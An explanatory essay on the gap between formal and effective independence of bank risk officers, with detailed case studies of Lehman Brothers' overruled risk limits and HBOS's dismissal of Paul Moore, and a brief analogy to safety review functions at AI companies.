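# Sidelined Risk Officers and the Gap Between Formal and Effective Independence

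## What a risk function does and what makes it independent

Banks make money by taking risks. They lend to people who may not repay, and they fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. A bank's risk function is the staff who measure those risks, set or monitor limits on them and challenge the people who take them. The chief risk officer (CRO) heads the function. Regulators want these staff to be independent of the traders and lenders they check, and a large bank can usually produce an organization chart and committee charters as evidence that they are.

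Firms with such charts have nevertheless failed, or lost billions on positions their own risk staff had measured. After the collapse of Lehman Brothers, Washington Mutual, MF Global and Silicon Valley Bank, the rescue of HBOS and a ruinous trading loss at Credit Suisse, investigators asked in each case why the risk function had not stopped the damaging decisions. Much of the answer is that risk staff had less freedom in practice than the rules gave them.

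### Measuring, limiting, reporting, challenging

Supervisors describe risk management as three "lines of defense". The first line is the business that takes the risk and must manage it. The second is the separate risk function that checks the business, along with the compliance staff who watch for breaches of law. If a trading desk wants to extend $300 million of credit to a hedge fund, the desk must judge whether the fund can repay, and a credit officer in the second line compares the request with the bank's limit for that client, say $250 million. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two work. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) uses this model throughout. The committee is an international group of bank supervisors, and national authorities adapt its guidance to their own law.

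In a real bank the boundary can be hard to see. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors commissioned after a client's default cost it about $5.5 billion, describes two teams that did risk work on hedge-fund clients. The first was part of the business, dealt with the clients and set their margin, meaning the collateral they had to post. Only the second team, which belonged to the second line, was independent. It gave each client a credit rating and set the exposure limits that the business had to monitor. The first team heard things from the client that the second did not, while the second held confidential figures on the client's assets and cash that the business could not see.

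A risk function has to measure an exposure before it can limit it. The best-known measure of market risk, the danger that prices move against the firm, is value at risk (VaR), which estimates the most a portfolio should lose over a fixed period, at a stated level of confidence, in normal markets. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million at 95 percent confidence expects to lose no more than $50 million on 19 trading days out of 20. Lehman used the 95 percent level internally and a stricter 99 percent level for its regulatory reporting, according to Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, the inquiry that followed the firm's bankruptcy. Neither figure measures the size of the loss on the remaining day, which could be $51 million or $5 billion, and this is a serious gap for a risk officer worried about the firm's survival.

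Stress tests partly fill that gap. The risk staff assume a disaster and estimate how much the bank would lose. If house prices fell by 30 percent, for example, a $10 billion mortgage book might lose $1.5 billion. In a reverse stress test, they start with a loss that would sink the bank and work out what events could cause it. Both kinds of test depend on someone choosing a severe enough scenario. The Basel Committee wants senior managers to approve the scenarios and directors to question them, and it expects the risk staff to propose action when the results are bad.

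Risk appetite is the total loss a firm says it is prepared to bear over a period. A bank with a risk appetite of $2 billion a year has decided in advance that it could lose that much and carry on. Lehman's managers defined theirs similarly, as the amount the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year from market moves, defaults by trading partners and one-off events. Valukas explains that the figure was meant to show how much revenue Lehman could lose before it had trouble paying its people, keeping its credit rating or holding the market's confidence. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, uses a looser definition in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). It defines risk appetite as the "aggregate level and types of risk" a firm will accept, which need not be a single number.

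A risk limit is a ceiling on a measured exposure, above which someone is supposed to act. Limits divide the appetite among the businesses. Of the $2 billion, the property lenders might get $500 million and the bond desk $300 million. An exposure above its limit is a limit breach, whether or not anyone acts on it. The risk staff may then tell the business to cut or hedge the position, or the bank may temporarily allow the excess. If the bank allows it, the Basel Committee expects the risk function to report the exemption to the board and keep monitoring the excess.

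A firm can also legitimately raise the limit. The Financial Stability Board accepts this as long as the firm stays within its overall risk appetite, for instance by shrinking another business. A raised limit alone is therefore weak evidence that a firm has sidelined its risk staff. It also matters who asked for the increase, who approved it, and whether the firm gave up anything in exchange.

Reporting a breach to the person who caused it is rarely enough. Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority, up to the board or the regulator. The Financial Stability Board gives the CRO a duty to tell the board and the chief executive promptly about any material breach that could push the firm past its risk appetite, and gives business heads a duty not to interfere with the risk function's work. The CRO also sees risks across the whole firm, which no division does. If three divisions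 each lend $400 million to office landlords, each within its own limit, only someone looking at all three will notice that the firm has lent $1.2 billion.

The last task, challenge, is the hardest to write into a charter. A risk officer reads the proposal for a new product or a large loan, disputes its assumptions, and presses for a smaller amount, more collateral, or a refusal. The Basel Committee wants banks to delay a new product if they lack the processes to manage its risks. There is some disagreement about how much formal power the officer should have over individual deals. Some banks seat the CRO on the committee that approves loans, which gives the CRO information and influence but makes it harder to criticize those loans later. Some banks let the CRO veto a loan but not vote for it.

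### Formal independence

Formal independence is the freedom from the business that a risk function has on paper, through rules, titles and reporting lines. It usually includes a reporting line separate from the business, access to the board, a budget that the business does not control, and protection from dismissal by the people whose risks the function checks. The Basel guidance covers all four. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks in the United States, more or less covers them too in its standards for large banks.

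| Mark | Basel Committee | OCC |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | The CRO reports directly to the board or its risk committee and runs no revenue-earning business | No executive of a front line unit (roughly, the first line) oversees a risk unit |
| Access to the board | Unrestricted, with the option of meeting directors without executives in the room | Unrestricted |
| Budget | The board or its risk committee approves it | No separate rule on who approves it, though the function must keep the staff it needs |
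| Protection from dismissal | The board or its risk committee approves any removal; the bank announces it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | The board or its risk committee approves appointment, removal and pay |

These marks of independence protect the CRO better from the heads of the businesses than from the chief executive. The OCC places the head of risk one level below the chief executive, who is also answerable for the bank's profits. It tries to make up for this by requiring the risk staff to tell the board when their assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's, but a CRO may not do so for fear of harming their career.

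Much of this rulebook was written after the failures it responds to. The OCC began pressing large banks informally in 2010 and turned its expectations into written guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced a 2010 text, and the current wording is in its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), which the committee released for comment in February 2026. Lehman, Washington Mutual and HBOS had all collapsed or needed rescue by the end of 2008, so they could not have broken these particular rules.

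In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, so they would cover fewer banks. As of August 2026, the guidelines still used the $50 billion threshold, and their provisions on reporting lines, board access and dismissal were unchanged.

### Effective independence

Effective independence is the function's actual ability to learn of a risk, object to it and change the decision without being punished. Four questions bring it out:

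1. Does the officer learn of the decision in time?
2. Can the officer object?
3. Does an objection change anything?
4. Does the officer keep the job afterwards?

No one can answer these questions from an organization chart. The answers are in dated e-mails, committee minutes and records of limit breaches, which outsiders seldom see until a firm has failed and someone has the power to demand them. Supervisors can look earlier, and the Financial Stability Board advises them to read board minutes and talk to directors to check that the board did not merely "rubber stamp" what management presented.

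The third question needs care because risk officers are sometimes wrong, and a board that hears an objection, weighs it and goes ahead has done its job. If every objection prevailed, the risk officer would be making the bank's decisions. But a long run of objections with no visible effect on price, size, timing or conditions counts against a firm. The fourth question is similarly difficult because a CRO may lose the post for poor work, and a firm that wanted to get rid of a critic would probably give the same reason.

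Calloway Bank, an invented example, shows how much formal and effective independence can differ. Its CRO reports to the board's risk committee, which approves her budget and meets with her alone every quarter. She may call the committee's chair at any hour, and only a board vote can remove her.

Calloway's chief executive decides to buy $4 billion of commercial property loans. The bank already holds $5 billion of these loans, and its limit is $6 billion. The deal team agrees on a price in March, but the CRO receives the papers too late, on the evening before the board votes in May. She could call the chair, but he has told her more than once that he expects her to settle differences with the chief executive first, and the chief executive is on a plane. She may attend the meeting but has no slot on the agenda, so in practice she cannot object.

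Five weeks later, at her quarterly private session, she presents a stress test. If property values fell by a quarter, the enlarged portfolio would lose about $1.1 billion, while the bank's risk appetite is $800 million a year for losses of all kinds. The directors thank her, note the paper in the minutes and raise the limit to $10 billion, which ends the breach but leaves the bank's exposure unchanged. In the autumn the chief executive proposes a reorganization of the risk function under a new head. Every formal protection is still in place when the board votes for it, announces her departure and tells the supervisor that the bank wanted a different set of skills.

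### Overruled, compliant or absent

When a bank takes a ruinous loss, the headline tends to be that risk management failed. That can describe three quite different conditions.

In one, the risk staff saw the danger and warned the people in charge, who went ahead anyway. Calloway's CRO was in this position by the time she reached her private session. The evidence is a dated warning and a later decision to go ahead, and the likely remedy is more authority for the officer or a more attentive board.

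In another, the risk function had the facts and gave way. The directors' committee at Credit Suisse described this most clearly. It found that business and risk staff alike "had all the information necessary" to grasp the danger and repeatedly failed to take decisive action. According to the committee, the risk systems worked and the controls were adequately designed. More formal power would have done little for staff who were not using the power they had. Competence, workload and the willingness to have an unpleasant conversation matter more here. Credit Suisse does not fit this pattern entirely, since the same report found that some individuals had raised concerns appropriately, and a single bank can have a few people who warn and a larger number who let the matter drop.

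The third condition is absence, meaning that the post is empty or its holder has no part in the decision. The post need not be the CRO's. Lehman had a CRO throughout 2007 and 2008, but Valukas found that the job of global head of market risk management, one level down, was vacant for both years. An empty post leaves no objections in the files, and a careless reader could mistake that for agreement.

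People confuse these conditions partly because the loss looks the same from outside, and partly because those involved have reasons to prefer one account. A dismissed officer tends to remember having given a warning, while the former employer tends to say that the warning was vague, late, or about something else. Only documents from the time can settle the matter, and they do not always do so.

Companies that build the most advanced AI models now face the same problem of self-policing. Several have set up a safety function, made up of the people and committees who assess a model's dangers and advise or decide on its training and release. Some have also published safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability or risk at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. These thresholds resemble risk limits, although what they measure is much harder to express in dollars.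 As in a bank, the company that wants to launch the product also pays the reviewers, and the same questions apply to them: whether they hear of a release in time, whether they can object, what an objection changes, and what happens to them afterwards.

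## Lehman Brothers, 2006 to 2008

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Over the previous two years, it had exceeded its internal limits by investing its own money in property and corporate takeovers. When its lenders lost confidence, it could not sell those assets quickly enough to survive. Its risk staff argued against part of this expansion, failed to count part of it, and at times vouched for limits that their superiors did not follow. Valukas, who investigated the collapse for the bankruptcy court, found that senior managers regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls, but he found no serious legal case against any of them for doing so.

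### The controls on paper

Lehman looked well protected, with a large staff who did nothing but risk management. They calculated each business line's exposure daily and ran monthly stress tests on 13 or 14 scenarios, some historical, such as the 1987 stock market crash, and some they devised themselves. Madelyn Antoncic, an economist, had been CRO since 2002. Lehman's standard slides on risk listed three core functions for her staff, one of which was to ensure that every transaction and product had an appropriate limit.

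Lehman's main control was its firm-wide risk appetite limit. Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a presentation for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the firm, defined risk appetite over one year at 95 percent confidence. Every day the risk staff compared the limit with the amount of risk appetite that the firm's positions used. Limits on a single business line were fairly soft, and a manager with enough authority could exceed them, but the firm-wide limit was the hardest. In July 2007 Jeffrey Goodman, the senior risk manager for the bond and property businesses, told SEC staff that VaR was more of a speed bump and that risk appetite was the "true, hard limit." According to the SEC's notes, Antoncic then came in and gave virtually the same speech.

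Lehman treated its firm-wide risk limit as flexible. If usage exceeded the limit, the matter went to a Risk Committee made up of Lehman's Executive Committee, the CRO and the chief financial officer. One witness told Valukas that this committee could respond only by cutting risk at once. Most of the others, including Antoncic, said that senior managers could also grant a temporary reprieve or raise the limit. The executives who had set the firm's growth targets therefore decided whether the limit applied to them, and the CRO was only one member of the committee.

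In 2006 and 2007, Antoncic's risk function reported to the head of a business line, although, as Valukas pointed out, SEC rules required an independent function that answered to senior management. David Goldfarb, an executive with whom Antoncic corresponded about the size of the limit, was global head of strategic partnerships, principal investing and risk, so he was responsible for both investing the firm's capital and checking how it was invested.

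### Making room for growth

Lehman had traditionally described itself as being in the "moving" business, meaning that it made or bought loans, packaged them and sold them on. In 2006 its chief executive, Richard Fuld, its president, Joseph Gregory, and its head of investment banking, Hugh McGee, steered it towards what insiders called "storage," or keeping assets as long-term investments. Fuld believed rival banks were making good money this way and that Lehman was missing out.

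The new assets were commercial property, stakes in private companies, and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry heavy debt. Most of these loans financed buyouts. All the assets were hard to hedge and hard to sell in a bad market. Lehman chose to leave much of the risk unhedged because senior officers feared the hedges would fail just when the assets lost value.

In a March 2006 strategy presentation, Goldfarb projected revenue growth of 13 percent a year, with the balance sheet, capital and risk appetite each growing by 15 percent. At the end of that year Lehman raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, or 43 percent. Antoncic had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion, an increase of 13 to 17 percent. That was close to the firm's own plan, so she was not trying to stop the expansion. Valukas describes the $3.3 billion figure as apparently a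 compromise between her and other senior managers. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit. The previous year's method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

In late 2006 Lehman's managers also decided to stop enforcing the firm's single transaction limit. Lehman had agreed with the credit rating agencies to limit the size of any one leveraged loan, as commercial banks did. The limit capped the loan itself at $3.6 billion and Lehman's calculated potential loss at $250 million. The Executive Committee could waive these caps, but Lehman told outsiders that it would do so only in "rare circumstances."

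They had a commercial reason. The limit depended partly on Lehman's equity, which was smaller than its competitors', so it kept the firm out of large deals that they could accept. Antoncic thought the firm should keep to the limit, partly because the terms of these loans were getting steadily worse for lenders. Alex Kirk, who ran the leveraged loan business and had more to gain from the change than she did, agreed with her. Fuld, Gregory and McGee overruled them both.

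By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 loans above the $250 million loss ceiling. On the loan for the buyout of First Data, a payments company, the calculated loss was $1.2 billion, nearly five times the ceiling. Across 24 of the largest deals, Lehman had promised roughly $10 billion more than the limit would have allowed. That month its staff considered raising the ceiling to $400 million and adopting a new method that halved every calculated loss by leaving out the risk of default. Together, these changes would have reduced the number of loans over the ceiling to nine without changing the amount Lehman had promised to lend.

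Antoncic also recalled telling Goldfarb and Steven Berkenfeld, who chaired the committee that reviewed individual loans, that the total exposure was getting too large and needed a limit. Berkenfeld answered that he liked all the deals. She replied that he could like one or another of them, but not all at once. A committee that reviews deals one at a time can have good reasons to approve each and still approve far too many.

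Lehman's stress tests could have shown the size of the danger, but they left out most of it. When Lehman adopted the tests in about 2005, it applied them only to assets it could readily trade. That was reasonable while the firm owned little else, and the SEC knew of the exclusion. The tests continued to omit property investments and private equity stakes after Lehman's business changed. Until late 2007 they also omitted, apparently by accident, loans the firm had promised but not yet funded. An internal audit in February 2007 recommended that Lehman address the main risks in its portfolio, including illiquidity and concentration, but the firm took no significant steps on private equity until 2008.

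Some experimental tests that year included positions that Lehman's regular tests left out. One estimated a maximum loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from those positions. Another put the loss at $13.4 billion and attributed $10.9 billion to them. In each case, the omitted positions accounted for about four-fifths of the estimated loss. Lehman had already bought the assets by then, and the risk staff never shared these results with senior management. The omission therefore cannot be blamed entirely on executives who refused to listen.

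### Archstone

Archstone-Smith was a listed company that owned more than 88,000 apartments across the United States. In May 2007 Lehman agreed to buy it in a joint venture with Tishman Speyer, a property company, for about $22 billion. Mark Walsh, Lehman's head of commercial property, drove the deal, and Fuld and Gregory strongly supported it. Lehman committed $250 million of permanent equity, about $2.3 billion of bridge equity and $8.5 billion of debt. Bridge equity is an ownership stake that a bank buys to complete a deal and plans to resell soon after. If the bank can't find a buyer, it keeps the stake and is among the first to bear any losses on the investment.

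Lehman's property business had a risk appetite limit of $720 million. It used $689 million without Archstone and $1.233 billion with it, 71 percent over the limit. It was obvious from the start that the purchase would also push the whole firm past its limit. Yet according to Valukas, Lehman does not appear to have worked out the effect on risk appetite systematically beforehand, or to have stress-tested its growing property book. The risk managers told him they had minimal input into the decision.

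This is the best-documented case of Antoncic's exclusion from a major decision. She knew the deal was under discussion because Goodman had e-mailed her about it on May 7, adding that Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, had significant concerns about the size of the property book. But Walsh, by his account to Valukas, had been told to double the risk in commercial property, and management eventually decided not to hold his group to any risk appetite limit.

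Lehman's Executive Committee and the committee that reviewed large commitments considered the purchase repeatedly and required Walsh to find a partner. Bank of America agreed to take half of the bridge equity and some of the debt. Lehman expected to sell half of its remaining bridge equity within two or three weeks of closing and the rest within six months. These were real efforts to reduce the risk, but they depended on finding buyers. By the time the purchase closed on October 5, Lehman and its partners had sold only $71 million of the deal's $4.6 billion in bridge equity. A week later, Lehman's total exposure was about $6 billion.

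For about eleven weeks, Lehman left its Archstone bridge equity out of its daily risk figures. The firm normally counted a deal as soon as it made the commitment, which for Archstone was in late May, but it did not add this one until August 13. When the staff later corrected the earlier figures, they found that the firm had been over its limit for much of the period since June 1. The July meeting at which Goodman and Antoncic assured the SEC that the limit was hard took place during those eleven weeks.

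Antoncic's own department was responsible for the omission. Her staff said their trial calculations for bridge equity gave varying results that they thought unreasonable, and they were waiting for a stable one. They may well have been sincere, since a year's losses are difficult to estimate for an asset with no market price. But while they waited, the firm's largest new risk was counted as zero, when a rough estimate would have been enough to reveal the breach. Antoncic told Valukas that she had not known about the omission and "hit the roof" when Goodman told her. If that is right, the CRO was vouching for a limit without knowing that the daily total left out the firm's biggest new commitment.

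### Raising the limit to meet the risk

Once the daily figures included Archstone, senior managers could see that Lehman had been over its risk limit for some time. Rather than reduce the risk, they raised the limit for the second time in a year, and then raised it again.

| Limit in force from | Firm-wide limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2006 | $2.3 billion | The starting point |
| December 2006 | $3.3 billion | Antoncic wanted $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion |
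| September 7, 2007 | $3.5 billion | Usage was already persistently above the old limit |
| December 3, 2007 | $4.0 billion | Lehman approved this on January 14, 2008, and backdated it |

Antoncic mildly resisted the September increase. On August 28, Goldfarb wrote to her and O'Meara that he thought the firm had already raised the limit to reflect its performance that year. She answered that they "did not close the loop on this" and should look again at the revenue forecast, because business was slowing. Lehman derived the limit from expected revenue, so a slowdown was a reason to lower it. Lehman raised the limit ten days later. In October, Goodman admitted to the SEC that the firm probably should not have raised the limit when it did.

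For the last increase, Lehman made several assumptions in the calculation more generous. It forecast 2008 revenue of $21 billion, 9 percent more than in 2007, while outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion. Valukas's financial advisers found that the 2007 assumptions would have produced a 2008 limit of about $2.5 billion rather than $4.0 billion. Backdating the increase removed every excess over the firm-wide limit from December 3 onwards.

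Lehman had not become better able to bear losses, and it was not giving up other risks in exchange. Its total capital ratio, which compares capital with the riskiness of assets, had fallen from 18.2 percent in early 2006 to 10.5 percent in August 2007, close to the SEC's 10 percent threshold. (Credit Suisse, too, later raised limits for a client that had outgrown them.)

Antoncic had a formal role in the procedure for dealing with a breach, but the procedure started late. The earliest written evidence that the Risk Committee considered the excess is an e-mail O'Meara sent on October 2, 2007, four months after the breach began. He noted that the committee had agreed to approve the excess temporarily because of unusual market conditions. Later that month he proposed deciding where to make cuts, and Goodman was willing to accept some losses to reduce the risk. Lehman did not sell assets aggressively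 until the second quarter of 2008.

A shortage of cash finally stopped the new lending. In July 2007 a group of finance and business executives projected that Lehman would be $11.4 billion short of long-term funding by the end of September. Early in August they shut down leveraged lending and commercial property deals for the rest of the quarter. Ian Lowitt, the joint chief administrative officer, connected the shortage to the limits in an e-mail to O'Meara: "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

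### What the directors heard

Lehman's board knew that the firm was taking more risk. In January 2007, managers told the directors about the large increase in the firm's risk limit and the plan to invest more of the firm's own money, and all the directors told Valukas they had agreed with the strategy at the time. They heard much less about where the strategy had broken the firm's own rules. No one told them that managers had stopped applying the single transaction limit, or that risk in the leveraged loan business had reached almost double its limit.

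Some of what the directors heard was accurate but gave a poor idea of the firm's current position. On June 19, O'Meara reported average usage for the quarter of $2.6 billion against a limit of $3.3 billion. But exposure had been climbing, so the average understated current usage, which was already close to $3.3 billion that day, excluding Archstone. On September 11, the board's finance and risk committee heard that usage had averaged $3.27 billion in August and that Lehman remained within its limit. By the day of the meeting, the firm was $97 million over a new limit that had been in place for only four days.

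On October 15, O'Meara told the full board that Lehman had exceeded its firm-wide limit of $3.5 billion. He said that average usage in the previous month had been $3.7 billion, about 6 percent above the limit. Usage that day was $4.269 billion, which was $769 million, or 22 percent, above the limit. O'Meara also said he told the directors that the firm could bear at least $4.0 billion of risk, but usage that day exceeded that figure too.

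The directors normally received a chart that showed usage beside the limit, but O'Meara had the limit removed from the chart before this meeting. He told Valukas that management was not troubled by the excess, that he did not want the board to conclude that Lehman was "out of bounds," and that he preferred to explain the matter in person. He did disclose the breach, but he did not say that it had lasted more than four months. He attributed it to a lack of buyers for what Lehman had hoped to sell and did not mention Archstone or the other new deals.

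A similar problem had arisen with mortgages that spring. In January 2007 Dimitrios Kritikos, a risk analyst, warned that Aurora, a Lehman subsidiary, had made its riskiest loans ever over the previous four months, each month worse than the one before, while competitors were pulling back. The borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers, but the loans were performing badly. Two months later, a presentation to the board on subprime lending included these loans in a wider category and described that category's credit performance as "not problematic." Gregory had asked the presenters not to go into too much detail because the directors were not sophisticated about the subject. The presenters said they left out the specific program because it was not subprime. Kritikos told Valukas that the omission was proper, which makes it hard to treat this as executives suppressing a warning.

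It is unclear how much difference fuller reports would have made. Many directors said they would have liked to know how large the breaches were and how long they lasted, and to discuss them with management. None said the information would have changed their views. They had approved a strategy of growing while competitors retreated, and some were similarly unconcerned about the gaps in the stress tests when Valukas asked.

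### The replacement of Antoncic

On September 20, 2007, Lehman announced that O'Meara would replace Antoncic as head of risk management from December 1. When he edited the board's chart in October, he was still chief financial officer but had been named her successor. The $4.0 billion limit took effect retroactively from his first working day in the role.

The press reported before the bankruptcy that Lehman had removed Antoncic because she opposed the growing pile of risky assets. Valukas did not find evidence that her removal was connected to the disputes over limits and disclosure in the preceding three or four months. His finding deserves weight because he had both the e-mails and the witnesses, but it is fairly narrow. Antoncic's clearest defeats, over the single transaction limit and the size of the 2007 increase, came in late 2006, well before those months. The SEC drew a more modest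 conclusion, noting its concern that the breaches had occurred while the CRO's post was in transition.

She lost the post but was still at Lehman in April 2008, when she asked a colleague why no one had got out of the way of a train wreck that everyone saw coming. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Good Reasons Why Lehman Failed*, she later blamed the bankruptcy on top management's "hubris" and its disregard for risk management principles. The overruled limits support the second charge. Her account does less to explain why her own department left out Archstone, or why she gave the SEC such a firm assurance in July.

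The evidence of a penalty for dissent is better in the case of Michael Gelband, who ran the fixed income division. His division traded bonds and held most of the new assets. He was in the first line, and he opposed several of the leveraged loans as too risky for what they paid. Lehman replaced him in May 2007. It said publicly that he was leaving to pursue other interests, but internally it cited "philosophical differences" over growth. There is evidence, including Gregory's interview, that Gelband lost the job partly because he did not expand the business aggressively enough. Fuld disputed this. He had regarded Gelband's objections to the loans as a quarrel about money, because the fixed income division carried the loans on its balance sheet but received only half the income, while McGee's bankers received the other half and carried none of the risk.

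Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, came from the firm's European business with no direct experience of fixed income, and within weeks he decided that Lehman's exposure to leveraged loans was "gargantuan." Nagioff and Kirk believed that Gelband had lost his job partly for opposing those loans, so they moved slowly. Nagioff thought he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld. On May 31 he brought him a specially prepared stress test that showed a possible loss of $3.2 billion. The figure surprised and concerned Fuld, and within a month he authorized a plan to cut the loan commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year.

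A division head could evidently persuade Fuld by showing him a large enough number. That makes the gaps in the regular stress tests look more serious, since more complete tests might have given him a similar figure months earlier. Lehman was also slow to change course. Between that conversation and the halt in August, it committed to another $25.4 billion of leveraged loans, because many deals were already under negotiation and its managers did not think they could drop them abruptly.

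### Why overruling the risk staff was lawful

Valukas had to decide whether the bankrupt firm had any "colorable" claims, meaning claims with enough support to be worth bringing, against the people who had run it. He found no such claims against officers or directors over risk management. He dealt separately with Repo 105, an accounting device that took assets off the balance sheet just before reporting dates.

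Valukas based his reasoning on the business judgment rule of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated. A court applying this rule presumes that the people who made a business decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. It will not substitute its own judgment if the decision had any rational business purpose. The rule traditionally protects directors, but he expected the Delaware courts to extend it to officers acting within their authority. A plaintiff who overcame the presumption would still have to prove gross negligence, which means recklessness or conduct beyond the bounds of reason. This is especially hard to prove against a bank, because a bank's business is deciding which risks to take.

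The main legal question for the executives was whether risk limits bound them. Valukas concluded that Lehman's limits and stress tests were tools to help managers decide and did not legally restrain them. The executives could set, exceed or raise a limit, provided they understood the basic facts of what they were buying. They met that standard on Archstone by discussing the deal over several weeks and altering its terms. They had also reported the firm-wide excesses to the SEC, whose policy was not to second-guess such decisions as long as the breach had been reported to the right people inside Lehman. Another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was much more critical and in 2008 called the firm "materially overexposed" to commercial property, but this did not make the earlier decisions reckless.

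Valukas also thought Lehman's executives would have a compelling reply to their own risk staff's evidence. Risk managers are more cautious than the people who take risks, and they naturally see limits as more binding. Vincent DiMassimo, a Lehman risk manager, wrote two weeks before the bankruptcy that the risk function "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm." An executive could answer that every risk manager feels this way and that DiMassimo was writing with hindsight. This reply is weaker against Kirk, Gelband and Nagioff, who ran businesses that took risks and objected to some of the same loans while Lehman could still refuse them.

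Also in the executives' favor, Lehman had limited its holdings of some of the complex mortgage securities that caused catastrophic losses at other firms, and it hedged its subprime mortgages successfully until early 2008. A court would have to judge the executives on the risks they had avoided as well as those they took.

The directors faced even less risk of being held liable. Lehman's charter protected them from personal liability for careless decisions, and Delaware law allowed them to rely on what management told them. They could be liable for poor oversight only if they had utterly failed to set up a reporting system or had consciously ignored the one they had. Lehman's board had a finance and risk committee and received reports on risk at every meeting.

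The officers also had no legal duty to send the board more bad news than they did. Valukas found no evidence that the directors had asked a question that management refused to answer or answered inaccurately. He noted that they had also never told management what risk information they wanted. Without such an instruction, the executives who had exceeded the limits could decide how much detail the board needed about the breaches.

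## HBOS and the dismissal of Paul Moore

At the British bank HBOS, a risk officer took his doubts directly to the directors, who at Lehman seldom heard such doubts. In 2004 Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk, told the HBOS board and its audit committee that the bank's sales culture had outpaced its controls. He lost his post at the end of that year. HBOS needed a rescue in October 2008, and the following February Moore made his account public in a memorandum to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Van Deventer (2009), in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*, reprinted the memorandum and commented that HBOS's managers had ignored a warning and "shot the messenger." This comment implies that HBOS dismissed Moore for warning it, which is disputed, and that he had warned of what later caused the bank's collapse, which is mostly wrong.

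The 2001 merger of Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland created HBOS. Its divisions had their own risk staff, and a central department called Group Risk was supposed to oversee them. Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, ran the part of Group Risk that checked compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. He was not a CRO and reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis, who oversaw risk.

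### What Moore told the directors

The FSA already had doubts about HBOS. In January 2004 it raised the bank's required capital ratio from 9 to 9.5 percent, and an FSA director told James Crosby, HBOS's chief executive, that the controls were "not adequate and behind the industry." *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, describes that meeting. The FSA also prompted a review in 2004 of the sales culture in Retail, the division that served households.

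Moore's department examined that culture and concluded that it had got out of control. By his account, he told the board, apparently in July 2004, to consider very carefully how much sales growth Retail could achieve "without putting customers and colleagues at risk." The company secretary left the remark out of the minutes. When Moore objected, Ellis replied that HBOS did not keep verbatim minutes and that he thought this minute was fine. HBOS did habitually keep summary minutes, and the FCA and PRA later had difficulty telling from them what the directors had discussed. The omission may have been routine, but it left Moore without a record of his most important warning.

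Something similar happened at the audit committee. Moore had submitted his full report on Retail, but it was missing from the committee's papers, so he circulated it late. Ellis reproved him in writing, saying that the directors had already seen the document and that sending it separately made it look as if the bank was making an issue of it. Moore said in 2009 that he had been making an issue of it. Moore recalled that the committee's chairman, Tony Hobson, thanked him and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

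Moore also told the committee about a "cultural indisposition to challenge" in parts of the firm. He suggested that someone in his job should report directly to a non-executive director, who would not be part of the management he was criticizing. According to Moore's memorandum, Ellis reprimanded him strongly on both occasions.

Relations with Retail were poor well before HBOS dismissed Moore. In an e-mail to Ellis in June 2004, he complained that people constantly questioned his team's competence and expected it to prove everything beyond reasonable doubt. He conceded in the same message that responsibility lay all around the organization, including in Group Risk.

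### Why a required post did not protect him

Moore was HBOS's "approved person" for compliance oversight and for preventing money laundering, two control functions that the bank had to fill with someone the FSA had approved. This gave the FSA a say in who took the job but no veto over a dismissal. In 2009 Moore proposed such a veto, along with a hearing before the non-executive directors. Bank regulators have since made the removal of a CRO a matter for the board. KPMG later found that HBOS had no defined process for making anyone so senior redundant, so the bank's own procedures did not help him either.

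On October 25, 2004, Ellis told the FSA in confidence that HBOS would create the post of group risk director for Jo Dawson, an executive from the sales side. Moore and Angela Smith, who headed financial and operational risk, were to report to her. Moore learned on November 8 that he was redundant, and he left on December 31. The people involved have since given several accounts of his departure.

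| Date | Speaker and audience | Account of the departure |
|---|---|---|
| November 10, 2004 | Crosby, to the FSA | HBOS and Moore had agreed that he would leave |
| Undated, about the time of the dismissal | Crosby, in writing, as Moore quotes him | The decision was Crosby's alone, and Moore had lost the confidence of key executives and non-executives |
| December 20, 2004 | Moore, to the FSA | HBOS dismissed him because he did his job well and made whistleblowing disclosures |
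| April 28, 2005 | KPMG, to HBOS's board | Poor relationships were a key factor, and there was no evidence that he had lost his job for doing it too well |
| February 2009 | Moore, to the Treasury Committee | HBOS presented a summary dismissal as a redundancy |
| Before April 2013 | Crosby, to a parliamentary commission, as Moore understood him | The post had become redundant |

Moore argued in The Herald that his post could not be made redundant because the regulator required it. That is only partly right. HBOS still needed someone to oversee compliance, but it could give that function to the new group risk director, and it asked the FSA to approve Dawson for it. The stronger objection to the redundancy explanation is that in late October HBOS had planned to keep Moore on under Dawson. If there was still a job for him then, Crosby's other explanation, a loss of confidence, fits the dates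 better.

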